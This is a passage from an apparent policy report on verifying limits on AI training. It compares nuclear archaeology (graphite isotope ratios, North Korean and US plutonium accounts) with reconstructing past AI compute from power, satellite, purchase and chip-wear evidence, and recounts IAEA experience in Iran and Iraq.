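Replay and zero-knowledge proofs can test only the records a state kept. If it kept none, or nobody trusts the ones it has, inspectors need evidence that the activity itself left behind. Nuclear specialists have worked on this problem since the end of the Cold War, because a country that disarms has to account for all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it ever made, and a few kilograms of hidden plutonium are enough for a bomb.

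Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, explained why operating records could not prove how much plutonium a reactor had made. Inspectors could check whether the reactor's fuel deliveries, power levels and plutonium output agreed with one another, and they could test the paper and ink of old logbooks. But people who knew the plant well could invent a consistent history and alter computer files without detection. Fetter proposed measuring parts of the plant that stay in place throughout its life, and called the new field nuclear archaeology.

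### From graphite to plutonium

A reactor runs by splitting uranium-235 atoms. In one designed to produce plutonium, each split releases about 2.4 neutrons. On average, one of them splits another atom and one turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which gives about a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Some of the remaining neutrons hit the reactor's permanent structure and change atoms there from one isotope to another. (Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass.) The more plutonium the reactor has made, the more of these atoms have changed.

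Fetter looked for radioactive products that last more than a century, don't occur naturally in significant amounts and can't be mistaken for contamination from the fuel. Ten of 67 long-lived candidates met all his criteria. He expected to estimate a reactor's plutonium production to within about 10%.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, developed the idea into the graphite isotope-ratio method. Many plutonium reactors hold their fuel in channels through a large stack of graphite, which slows the neutrons down. Operators replace the fuel often but leave the graphite in place. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, describes the procedure:

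1. A machine enters the fuel channels and cuts out plugs of graphite, about one centimetre wide and two long, at precisely measured positions.
2. Technicians clean the plugs, because leaking fuel may have contaminated the surface. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, then measures the isotopes of trace elements such as boron or titanium.
3. Analysts calculate how many neutrons passed through each plug.
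4. A computer model of a fuel channel and the surrounding graphite converts that exposure into plutonium made nearby. For one spot in BEPO, an early British reactor, the result was about 0.16 grams per centimetre of fuel.
5. Analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional curve to these local results and add up the plutonium across the whole core.

Boron shows how the third step works. Natural boron contains about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11, but boron-10 absorbs neutrons much more readily. After a total exposure of Φ neutrons per square centimetre, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 is approximately

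R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

where R₀ is the natural ratio, about 0.25, and σ is the effective target area that a boron-10 atom presents to slow neutrons, about 3.8×10⁻²¹ square centimetres. If the laboratory measures a ratio of 0.025, a tenth of the natural value, then σΦ is 2.3 and the exposure was about 6×10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. Analysts don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because they know the natural ratio.

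Boron is useful only in lightly used reactors. By Fetter's figures, a graphite reactor that ran for 40 years at half capacity would have about ten times that exposure, leaving almost no boron-10 to measure. Titanium isotopes change more slowly, so analysts use them for heavily used reactors.

The result is an upper limit on the plutonium available for weapons, because chemical plants lose 1–2% of it while separating it from used fuel. Some reactors also use spare neutrons to make tritium, another bomb ingredient. Fetter found it virtually impossible to distinguish plutonium production from tritium production using neutron exposure alone.

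### How well the method has worked

The main test took place at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. Analysts measured titanium at 90 places in one reactor. They did not know the operator's figure, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports that they estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, while the operator had declared 3.633 tonnes.

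One match this close does not show that the method is usually accurate to a tenth of a percent. Wood and colleagues, who work at the laboratory that developed it, give a standard error below 2% for graphite reactors with well-known designs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*, expects an error of 3–7%, depending on how much inspectors know about the reactor. American and Russian scientists also tried the method on weapons-plutonium reactors at Hanford in the United States and Seversk in Russia, but the panel found no published quantitative results. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from a civilian reactor with a cooperative owner.

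Laboratories have since tried similar measurements on metal parts from research reactors and heavy-water reactors. In 2022, an American team returned to Trawsfynydd for a joint sampling demonstration with the British.

### North Korea in 1992 and 2008

In 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had separated plutonium only once, obtaining about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the separation plant and sent the dust to laboratories.

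Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. A sample analysed in 1992 would contain about five atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 if it was separated in 1991, ten if in 1990, and 16 if in 1989. The laboratories found evidence of separation in all three years. The plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, although both should have come from the same batch.

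The IAEA's dust analysis contradicted North Korea's declaration but couldn't show how much plutonium was missing, because dust from a small batch looks much like dust from a large one. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year, its engineers unloaded the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods without preserving a reliable record of their positions, so inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from the rods.

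In May 2008, North Korea gave American diplomats about 18,000 pages of operating records for the reactor and the separation plant, going back to 1986. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculated that the reactor made about 0.89 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, but had to assume that it ran at 20 to 25 megawatts for 70% to 80% of the time, which gives a range of 4.5 to 6.5 kilograms a year. Genuine daily power readings would remove most of that uncertainty.

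The records alone were not enough to establish that they were accurate. They also covered only plutonium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant.

Graphite samples would have provided an independent check. The United States said in October 2008 that North Korea had agreed to sampling, but North Korea denied this after the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea stopped cooperating with inspectors in April 2009.

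Even with samples, the method gives only a reactor's lifetime total. To measure production during a 500-day break, inspectors would need samples from before and after it. Suppose the North Korean reactor had already made 50 kilograms of plutonium, then ran at 25 megawatts for 80% of the break and made another nine. If each estimate of the lifetime total had an independent error of 5%, the estimate for the break would be uncertain by about four kilograms. Using the same model and sampling positions both times would reduce that uncertainty because some errors would cancel.

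### Why uranium enrichment is harder to reconstruct

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. An enrichment plant increases that share to a few percent for most power stations, or to about 90% for weapons. The same equipment can often do either, and no part of it changes in proportion to the amount of weapons uranium it has made.

The waste, known as tails, is more useful. Fetter calculated that a tonne of tails could be left over from making either 220 kilograms of power-station fuel or 5.5 kilograms of weapons uranium. To tell which had been made, he suggested measuring uranium-234, a rare isotope lighter than uranium-235. Making weapons uranium leaves about 11% less uranium-234 in the tails than making fuel enriched to 3%.

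That difference is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10%. Inspectors would need to know which ore the plant used and have access to all the tails. Interpretation would be harder still for plants that made several products at once or mixed in uranium recovered from reactors. The method would suit a small, simple programme such as South Africa's better than the huge American and Soviet ones.

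Wood and colleagues describe experiments on another possible trace, the thin layer of corrosion that uranium gas leaves inside centrifuges. Different depths in the layer might correspond to different periods of production, but the corrosion may stop building up long before the centrifuge stops running. In 2014, they concluded that there was no accurate way to estimate how much weapons uranium a country had produced. The best estimate for Russia was uncertain by 120 tonnes, compared with eight tonnes for plutonium.

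#### Comparing different kinds of evidence

Researchers have since proposed combining the evidence in one analysis. They would simulate a declared production history, predict what it should have left in reactors, waste and stored bomb material, and compare those predictions with measurements and operating records. The published demonstration so far uses a hypothetical case to show how the analysis could detect a falsified history. The method requires access to many sites. *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, published by a United Nations research institute, includes a chapter on "cooperative nuclear archaeology".

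The approach relies on links between plants. If a country enriches uranium recycled from its reactors, the product contains uranium-236, which forms in reactors. In an example from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 320 kilograms of weapons uranium containing this isotope imply that the country also made about 70 kilograms of plutonium and left almost 100 tonnes of enrichment tails. A country that hid the plutonium would have to make its uranium accounts and waste consistent with its false declaration.

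### A small error can hide many bombs

The United States has published an unusually detailed account of its plutonium, *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012). It reports that the government produced 103.4 tonnes and acquired 8.3 tonnes from other sources. After subtracting explosions, waste, decay and transfers, the department had 2.4 tonnes more on its books than it could find in its stores. That is enough for about 400 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about six kilograms.

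*Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the department's 1996 account, attributes such differences to poor measurements, spills, recording errors and material stuck inside equipment. The department does not regard this plutonium as stolen. About two-thirds of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurements were less accurate. Cleaning out old plants has since recovered 0.4 tonnes, and the department believes much of the rest went into waste it had underestimated.

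But the amount of plutonium in the waste is uncertain too. The department's estimate was 3.9 tonnes in 1994 and 9.7 tonnes in 2009. The Institute for Policy Studies, in *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, made a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes. So even a government trying to keep honest accounts can be unable to prove to a suspicious rival that it has not hidden enough plutonium for a hundred bombs.

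| Plutonium estimate | Uncertainty or difference | Equivalent in six-kilogram bombs |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, assuming 50 kg and a 5% error | 2.5 kg | less than one |
| Russia, from graphite samples at all 13 reactors (projected) | 1.45 tonnes | about 240 |
| United States, unexplained difference | 2.4 tonnes | 400 |
| Russia, from available information | 8 tonnes | about 1,330 |

Wood and colleagues, who made the projection for Russia, assume an error of about 3.2% at each reactor but only 1% for the total, because independent errors partly cancel. If a flaw in the computer model pushed every estimate in the same direction, the errors would not cancel, and the total would be off by about 4.7 tonnes, enough for 780 bombs. Inspectors could use the method to show that a small producer had hidden a single bomb's worth, but for a large producer they can only put an upper limit on the size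 of a hidden arsenal.

### What makes a physical trace useful

Graphite works well because a reactor can't make plutonium without neutrons, and some of them inevitably hit the graphite. Traces that production leaves only by accident are much less reliable. In the mid-1990s, American experts analysed five samples from two enrichment plants to see what foreign inspectors might learn. They found traces of weapons-grade plutonium that had arrived in recycled uranium, but no highly enriched uranium, even though three of the samples came from a plant that had made it until 1992. When a trace can easily be absent after production, failing to find it is only weak evidence that no production took place.

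To be useful, a trace must also last until inspectors can examine it. Isotope ratios in graphite remain readable for decades, but the heat from a data centre disappears within hours. The object carrying the trace must survive too. Trawsfynydd's owners are preparing to dismantle it, and the United States has sealed several old plutonium reactors in protective enclosures, which makes sampling more expensive. The International Panel on Fissile Materials wants countries to preserve reactor cores until international teams have sampled them.

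Finally, faking the trace has to take more effort than a cheat is willing to make. Gesh considers the graphite method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can produce the changes in isotope ratios that it measures. A state can't reverse those changes, so to make a reactor look less used it would have to replace the graphite with graphite that had the right neutron exposure at every point inspectors might sample. Enrichment waste, known as tails, is easier to remove, but the quantities can be enormous. Fetter estimated that hiding a tenth of America's production of weapons uranium would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of tails.

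## Reconstructing past AI compute use from physical traces

Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made from its graphite, but nobody has found a part of a data centre that gives similar evidence of past AI training. Training requires chips, electricity and cooling, but so does answering customers' questions on the same machines. Without trustworthy logs, inspectors therefore have to estimate the most work a known stock of chips could have done, and check whether the unexplained share is large enough for a forbidden training run.

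### The compute balance

Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting. For a known site, the balance is

unexplained computation = (chips × time × achievable speed) − verified work − confirmed idle capacity

In the worked example, the first term is about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the state can prove that permitted work used the equivalent of 450 days of the whole site's capacity and that power cuts lasted 35.5 days. That leaves 14.5 days, or 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly enough for the forbidden run. But a 5% error in the first term is 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP, more than the whole run, so the true remainder could be anything from zero to 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP.

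The precision inspectors need depends on how often they are willing to be wrong. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and the inspectors want to accuse an innocent state at most 5% of the time and catch a guilty one at least 95% of the time. They can meet both targets only if the violation is at least 3.3 times the standard error of the balance.

| Standard error of the balance | In FLOP | Smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect | The same run in whole-site days |
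|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7×10²⁵ | 5.7×10²⁵ | 82 |
| 2% | 6.9×10²⁴ | 2.3×10²⁵ | 33 |
| 0.88% | 3.0×10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 14.5 |
| 0.088% | 3.0×10²³ | 10²⁴ | 1.5 |

Inspectors can count the surviving chips exactly, but how fast the chips ran is much harder to establish. Utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work) can vary from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. The example assumes 40%. If the state's engineers secretly reached 41.2%, they could do all the declared work and still fit in the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues also cite Meta's report that training speed for its Llama 3 model varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At the example site, a 2% difference in speed would provide more than two-thirds of the compute needed for a forbidden run.

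Only independent errors cancel when estimates for many chips are added together, as with plutonium estimates from several reactors. A random 5% error on each of 20,000 chips shrinks to 0.035% for the whole site, but an error from a wrong assumption about the speed of every chip does not shrink.

Inspectors could avoid underestimating past computation by assuming the highest plausible speed, but this would make inefficient states look guilty. If they assumed 50% utilisation and an honest state had managed 40%, the balance would show 8.6×10²⁵ FLOP of unexplained computation, enough for eight forbidden runs. Baker and colleagues suggest helping the state to reach the assumed efficiency, but this can't change how efficiently past computation ran. If inspectors and the state timed the site's usual jobs together before the break, they could narrow the range of plausible speeds, though the state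 could still improve its software later.

### Electricity and cooling records

Baker and colleagues also describe estimating computation from power use:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is the power that the chips draw, and E is the number of operations they perform per joule. E depends on the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and how often the chips fetch data from memory, so they can perform different numbers of operations with the same amount of electricity.

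A state could hide work from a check of electricity records by misreporting which server did which job. Suppose that, with a given amount of electricity, one server can do either 100 units of training or 200 units of customer work, and another can do either 200 units of training or 100 units of customer work. The state could claim that the first server did training and the second did customer work, when they actually did the reverse. The electricity records would match the claim, but the servers would have done twice the declared work. Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations that assign work to servers efficiently.

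During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because fetching stored copies would be slower. A state could also use this recalculation as an excuse for extra electricity use.

*How to Catch a GPU* gives a figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the example site would use roughly 240 gigawatt-hours during the break and 7 gigawatt-hours for the forbidden run. Electricity bills can survive for decades. Like power meters, they would expose a forbidden run that used the whole site while the state logged it as idle, but probably not one spread over 580 chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, accept that such coarse estimates may detect only large violations.

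Cooling records can be used to check electricity bills, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Someone who lowered the electricity figures would also have to alter the records of pumps, chillers and water use. But chillers work harder in hot weather, so the two sets of records will never match exactly. A government that controls the electricity and water utilities could change both sets. Wasil and colleagues point out that a data centre inside a power plant could hide its consumption.

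### Satellite and thermal images

The inspected state can't alter images that its rival or a foreign company has already stored. Inspectors can search these archives years later for new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

How easily a data centre can be detected from above depends mainly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The 10 MW threshold comes from that one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The 580 chips in the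 example would need only about 0.6 MW.

Infrared images can also show whether a site was giving off heat when the satellite passed overhead. Wasil and colleagues consider them promising for finding concealed sites, but note that a state could hide the heat by building underground or releasing it into a large body of water. Because the heat doesn't last, only images taken at the time are useful. If an image from day 212 shows the cooling system running hard, a log that records every chip as idle that day is false, but a log that records permitted work is consistent with the image.

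### Chip purchase and manufacturing records

Purchase records help establish the number of chips, a different part of the balance. They are hard to fake because many are held outside the inspected state. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A false sales history would have to match the records of manufacturers, shippers and customs offices, perhaps in several countries. A state with its own advanced chip factories would control more of this evidence.

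The records are far from complete. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. The paper estimates that investigators could trace many of the other chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed in the example, a million chips could complete the forbidden run in seven hours.

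Wasil and colleagues list shell companies, older chips and domestic manufacture as ways around financial and customs monitoring. Even a perfect sales record would show only who had the chips.

### Counters in drives and chips

Many devices count their hours of operation. Storage drives do this through a system called SMART, so a drive that ran throughout the break should show 12,000 extra hours.

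These counters are easy to falsify. Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* describes supposedly new drives that had already run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that people can reset the SMART values. Investigators found the real hours in a second, less accessible log, but Tom's Hardware's *Seagate hard drive controversy persists* reports that fraudsters then learned to change that log too. Investigators could still check the hours recorded for each read head. If resellers can do this for a small profit, an intelligence service could do it more thoroughly.

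AI chips also have counters, but they are poorly suited to measuring past use. Nvidia's data-centre chips keep a lifetime count of memory errors, but these occur too irregularly to be used for estimating how many hours a chip has run. Their energy counter resets whenever someone reloads the driver software.

### Wear in transistors

Transistors slow down slightly with use because electric fields gradually create defects in them. This wear is the closest thing in a chip to the changes in a reactor's graphite. Most research on measuring it aims to detect used chips sold as new. No published study appears to have used it to estimate how much work an AI accelerator had done.

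One common sensor is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters (circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1). The signal never settles, and it repeats at a frequency of

f = 1 ÷ (2 × n × t)

where n is the number of inverters and t is the delay in each one. Five inverters with a delay of 20 trillionths of a second give five billion cycles per second. As the transistors age, t increases and f falls.

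For *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (2024), Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues put these loops into 298 programmable chips that had spent seven years in a European particle accelerator. Over six months, the median loop slowed by 0.05%. When technicians replaced one board with another that had been used elsewhere, the measured frequency changed by 11.24%, over 200 times the median slowdown. Inspectors would therefore need a measurement of each chip from before the break.

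With that baseline, the method could answer some useful questions. Continuous readings from the same chips showed a median slowdown of 0.064% in 280 days. If AI chips aged at that rate, 500 days of work would slow them by about 0.11%, and the 14.5-day run by only 0.003%. Inspectors would be unlikely to detect a short run on the whole site, but they might be able to tell whether 580 spare chips had stayed in storage throughout the war.

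New chips also age much faster than old ones. In *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020), two benchmark circuits underwent about 31% and 43% of their first year's change in the first month. A chip already used heavily for two years might therefore show little extra wear from the break.

*Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that high voltages and temperatures speed up transistor ageing, so a badly cooled chip can look more heavily used than it was. IBM built ageing monitors into its z196 processors, and Lanzieri and colleagues report that the results from four systems over 500 days depended on the systems' environment. Transistors also partly recover when they are not under stress. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022) included rest periods while artificially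 ageing nine of its 35 test chips at up to 135 °C, and these rest periods made the used chips harder to identify.

#### Wear in memory cells

Memory can show wear without a special sensor. In a common type of on-chip memory, each cell has two halves that push it toward opposite values when the power comes on. If the cell has held a 1 for a long time, the half that kept it there has aged more, so the cell is more likely to start as a 0.

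*Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) used artificially aged microcontrollers to estimate how well a chip's aging reveals past use. Without knowledge of the software, the method correctly distinguished new from used chips 73% of the time after about five months of use and 84% after five years. Knowing the software raised those figures to 83% and 92%. These results concern only whether a chip had been used, which is much easier to determine than how many hours it had run.

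When the memory held ordinary English text, accuracy fell to 64–70%, because both halves of many cells aged almost equally. AI chips constantly overwrite their on-chip memory, so it may hold an even weaker trace. Six weeks without power reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. Williams and colleagues estimate that someone who controls the supply voltage could reverse five years of wear in seven days. They doubt that most counterfeiters would make the effort, but a state hiding a treaty violation might.

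### What traces of work leave out

Suppose two identical sites run at full power for 14.5 days. One trains a forbidden model while the other serves permitted users. Both jobs consist largely of matrix multiplication, so the electricity bills, thermal images, drive hours and transistor wear could be almost the same.

Detailed readings of power use or of traffic between chips might distinguish the two jobs, but only if sensors recorded them at the time. A monthly electricity bill doesn't show how power use varied within the month, and wear on the chips indicates only their total use. These traces are most useful when the state claims that its chips were idle, absent or destroyed. If it claims that they did permitted work, inspectors have to test the work itself, for example by replaying it.

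### What a surviving model can show

Finding a forbidden model would be more direct evidence. Inspectors could estimate the computation used to train it from the rule that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. They can count the parameters exactly, but the finished weights don't show how many tokens were used. A model with 280 billion parameters would need about six trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspectors' token estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the total could be anywhere from 5×10²⁴ to 2×10²⁵ FLOP. They could also compare the model's abilities with those of models whose training is known. However, Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may rapidly increase what developers can achieve with the same computation, so a capable model may have needed less computation than its abilities suggest.

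A model can also contain clues about its date. If it can describe events from the war's second year, someone must have trained or updated it after they happened. But a brief update could have added that knowledge to an old model, and the state could have stolen the model or copied one that a foreign developer had published. The inspectors would still need evidence that the model was trained on the state's own chips.

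A model lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy, and copies may turn up in captured weapons or on a defector's disk. Failing to find a copy is very weak evidence that the model never existed, since the state can delete it or hide it on a single drive. The state could also train a smaller, permitted model on the forbidden model's answers and present only the smaller one.

### Hidden, smuggled and scattered chips

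The compute balance leaves out any chips inspectors don't know about, and 580 such chips would be enough for the forbidden run. If inspectors find an unregistered chip, they may be able to use its serial number to trace the seller and the rest of the shipment.

A hidden site can be small. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment, so six containers could hold the 580 chips. The state could put each container in a different town, where it would use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across several sites loses little efficiency. Even if half the efficiency were lost, twelve containers would be enough.

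Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Small groups of chips can work together, but each chip still has to come from a factory.

Larger sites are harder, but not impossible, to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. A state might be able to conceal it completely once it was operating. Satellites would be more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance if they monitored fabrication yards and cable-laying ships. The repairs that large training runs currently need would be extremely difficult underwater, and an underground site would be much easier to maintain.

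A site that size could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days, so nobody would need one that large to break the example treaty. Such a site becomes relevant under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which some proposals use and which the site would take about 289 days to reach.

### Chips destroyed in the war

A chip reported as destroyed may be working somewhere else. If 1,000 of the example site's chips disappear at the start of the break, they could have performed 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP by the end. The gap in the state's balance would be the same whether it lost the chips in a fire or hid them.

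The date of destruction matters as well. Suppose an attack destroyed 5,000 chips on day 250, but the state says it happened on day 100. The false date would hide 150 days of work, or 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP. A satellite image might show when the building burned, but not whether the chips were still inside.

A cautious accounting would treat each missing chip as working until evidence shows otherwise. The best evidence would be the chip's remains, with a legible serial number that matches the register. A state should therefore photograph and keep damaged boards, ideally in front of a neutral witness, even if they no longer work. If a bomb leaves nothing recognisable, inspectors may have to accept a range of possible totals.

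### Which violations the traces could reveal

The prospects for reconstruction depend heavily on the size of the run. The table covers runs that last the full 500 days and for which nobody has reliable logs.

| Forbidden run | Chips and power needed | At a hidden site | At the declared example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 58 chips, 0.06 MW | Physical traces would rarely reveal it | The balance would need a standard error of about 0.09%, which is unrealistic |
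| 10²⁵ FLOP | 580 chips, 0.6 MW | Purchase records offer the best chance, and images would probably miss it | The balance would need a standard error below 0.9%, which is doubtful even with good power data |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,800 chips, 6 MW | Purchase and electricity records together could be informative, with images as a supplement | A standard error of 5% would be good enough |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58,000 chips, 58 MW | Images, electricity and purchase records would probably expose it unless the state hid it well | The site could not do this much work in 500 days |

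Even in the last row's case, a determined cheat could go undetected. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Combining traces helps most when no single deception can defeat them all. Bills and cooling logs from one state-owned utility are a weaker combination than foreign sales records, the rival's own images and the inspectors' count of surviving chips. For a declared site, the most useful addition would be measurements from before the break of each chip's wear and the speed and power use of typical jobs. Even then, at 10²⁵ FLOP, physical traces would mainly help inspectors decide which claims to test and where to look.

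## What inspectors concluded when records were sealed, missing or destroyed

Weapons inspectors have had to judge states whose records they couldn't read or could no longer find. South Africa destroyed its bomb designs before admitting that it had built bombs, but inspectors accepted its account. Iraq destroyed weapons without properly documenting it, and inspectors could not confirm its account, although its main claim was true. Iran locked up camera recordings from its nuclear sites, and inspectors still can't say what has happened in the country.

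### Iran: recordings under seal

In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. In February 2021 Iran ended the deal's extra inspections but allowed the IAEA's monitoring equipment to keep running. The equipment included cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a temporary "technical understanding" that the equipment would keep collecting data for three months, later extended by one month.

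Iran held the data. Inspectors could see it only if the two sides revived the deal, and Iran said it would otherwise destroy it (Davenport, 2021, *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*). The understanding lapsed on 24 June 2021. Iran's parliamentary speaker then declared that the IAEA would never get the recordings, while a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had not decided whether to delete them (World Nuclear News, *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires*). In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could replace the storage media and that the recordings would stay in Iran under joint seals (text in the Iran Primer, *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*).

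The seals could reveal tampering, but there was no copy of the recordings outside Iran. Their release also depended on a political deal that either side could refuse, so the recordings became something to negotiate over.

#### The missing storage unit

On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. Iran blamed Israel and removed the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could not examine the cameras until 4 September, 73 days after the attack. They found that the storage unit from one destroyed camera was missing from the debris.

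Iran insisted that the sabotage had destroyed the records. Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that the unit had simply vanished. Iran also suggested that the attackers might have hacked the cameras, which Grossi called absurd. It kept replacement cameras out until December, when the workshop had already been running again for months. Masterson cites a newspaper report that the workshop had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges since August.

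On 1 December, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had started enriching uranium with 166 advanced centrifuges at another site, Fordow. Asked whether they came from Karaj, Grossi said that would be "a logical conclusion". Inspectors can count installed machines to estimate the minimum a workshop produced while no camera was running, but that count leaves out any machines that went into a warehouse.

Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when an unbroken chain of observation lets them rule out unnoticed changes since their last check. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) concluded that the agency could no longer fully recover this continuity for two important centrifuge parts. The agency could still test whether Iran's future declarations were consistent with the surviving data, but consistency is a weaker finding, because a declaration can match every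 recording and still omit parts that the workshop made between recordings.

#### Cameras removed, workshops bombed

In June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove monitoring equipment, including 27 cameras. Inspectors first removed the cameras at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan, and stored them and their data under seal at those sites. The IAEA said the recordings might still be enough to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back in place within three to four weeks, but they were not.

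Three months later, Grossi said the agency would also have to establish whether the existing recordings were complete and accurate. "Even then, considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water, he said (The Jewish Press, 2022). Inspectors had almost 16 months of possible recordings, but each month without cameras made them less useful for working out how many centrifuges Iran had.

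Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the strikes hit the Tehran Research Centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan and destroyed two buildings at Karaj. The strikes may therefore have destroyed some of the sealed recordings, though the agency's description of the damage does not mention them. The IAEA had already permanently lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges.

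#### The position in late 2026

The strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium itself. Just before the strikes, they estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to the 90% usually used in weapons. They left the country for safety reasons, and in July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. That June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges or whether enrichment had stopped. Earlier that year, agency analysts had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. They could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

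In September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Two months later, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material from peaceful uses, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. This does not mean the agency found a diversion. The year before, its board had declared Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites, but had not found that Iran was building a bomb.

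Returning AI inspectors could draw the same distinction. If a state withheld records, they could condemn it for doing so and refuse to certify that it had carried out no forbidden training runs, without claiming to know that it had.

### Iraq: weapons destroyed without proof

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to destroy them under the supervision of a new inspection body, UNSCOM. The IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq declared some of the weapons and secretly destroyed many of the others that summer. It admitted this in 1992 but offered little documentation of what it had destroyed. No outsider had watched the destruction, and the Iraqi government held any records that existed.

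In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed him for hiding them. The discovery helped inspectors reconstruct the programmes but made Iraq's later claims that it had no more documents much harder to believe. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, which was broadly correct, but the documents contained far more about making the weapons than about destroying them.

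#### Missiles and anthrax

Missiles were easier to account for than biological agents. Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, so inspectors had a total that did not depend only on Iraq's word. They accounted for 817 by comparing records of launches and tests with the wreckage of missiles Iraq had secretly destroyed.

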